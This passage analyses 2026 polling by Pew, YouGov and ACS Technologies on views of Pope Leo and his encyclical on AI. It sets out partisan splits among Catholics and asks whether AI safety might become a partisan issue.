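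Leo's standing among Republicans has fallen. Pew Research Center's *More Catholic Democrats than Republicans View Pope Leo Favorably* (2026) compares August 2025 with a survey that began the day after the encyclical came out. Favourable views dropped from 84 to 72 percent among Catholic Republicans and from 89 to 84 percent among Catholic Democrats. Unfavourable views among the Republicans rose from 6 to 22 percent. The encyclical is an unlikely cause, since Leo had spent part of that spring in a public quarrel with President Trump over the war in Iran. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans in April whose view of the war they shared, party mattered far more than church:

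| Group | Agree more with Leo | Agree more with Trump and Vance |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 85 percent | 4 percent |
| Independents | 50 percent | 15 percent |
| Republicans | 10 percent | 66 percent |
| Catholics | 42 percent | 31 percent |
| Protestants | 39 percent | 44 percent |

Democrats were 75 points more likely than Republicans to side with the pope, but Catholics were only 3 points more likely than Protestants. If AI safety becomes partisan in the same way, conservative Catholics may discount Leo's views on AI as some of them discounted Francis's views on the climate. The issue had not become that partisan by early summer, since the 65 percent majority who thought AI was moving too fast must have included people from both parties.

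A later survey could still use an earlier one as a baseline. ACS Technologies' *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) describes a poll that asked 1,500 Americans about AI, among other topics, in March, two months before the encyclical. ACS sells software to churches, and its questions were not about catastrophe. Repeating the questions would show whether Catholics had changed their minds more than other people had, but a researcher would still have to separate the pope's influence from that of other arguments about AI that year.
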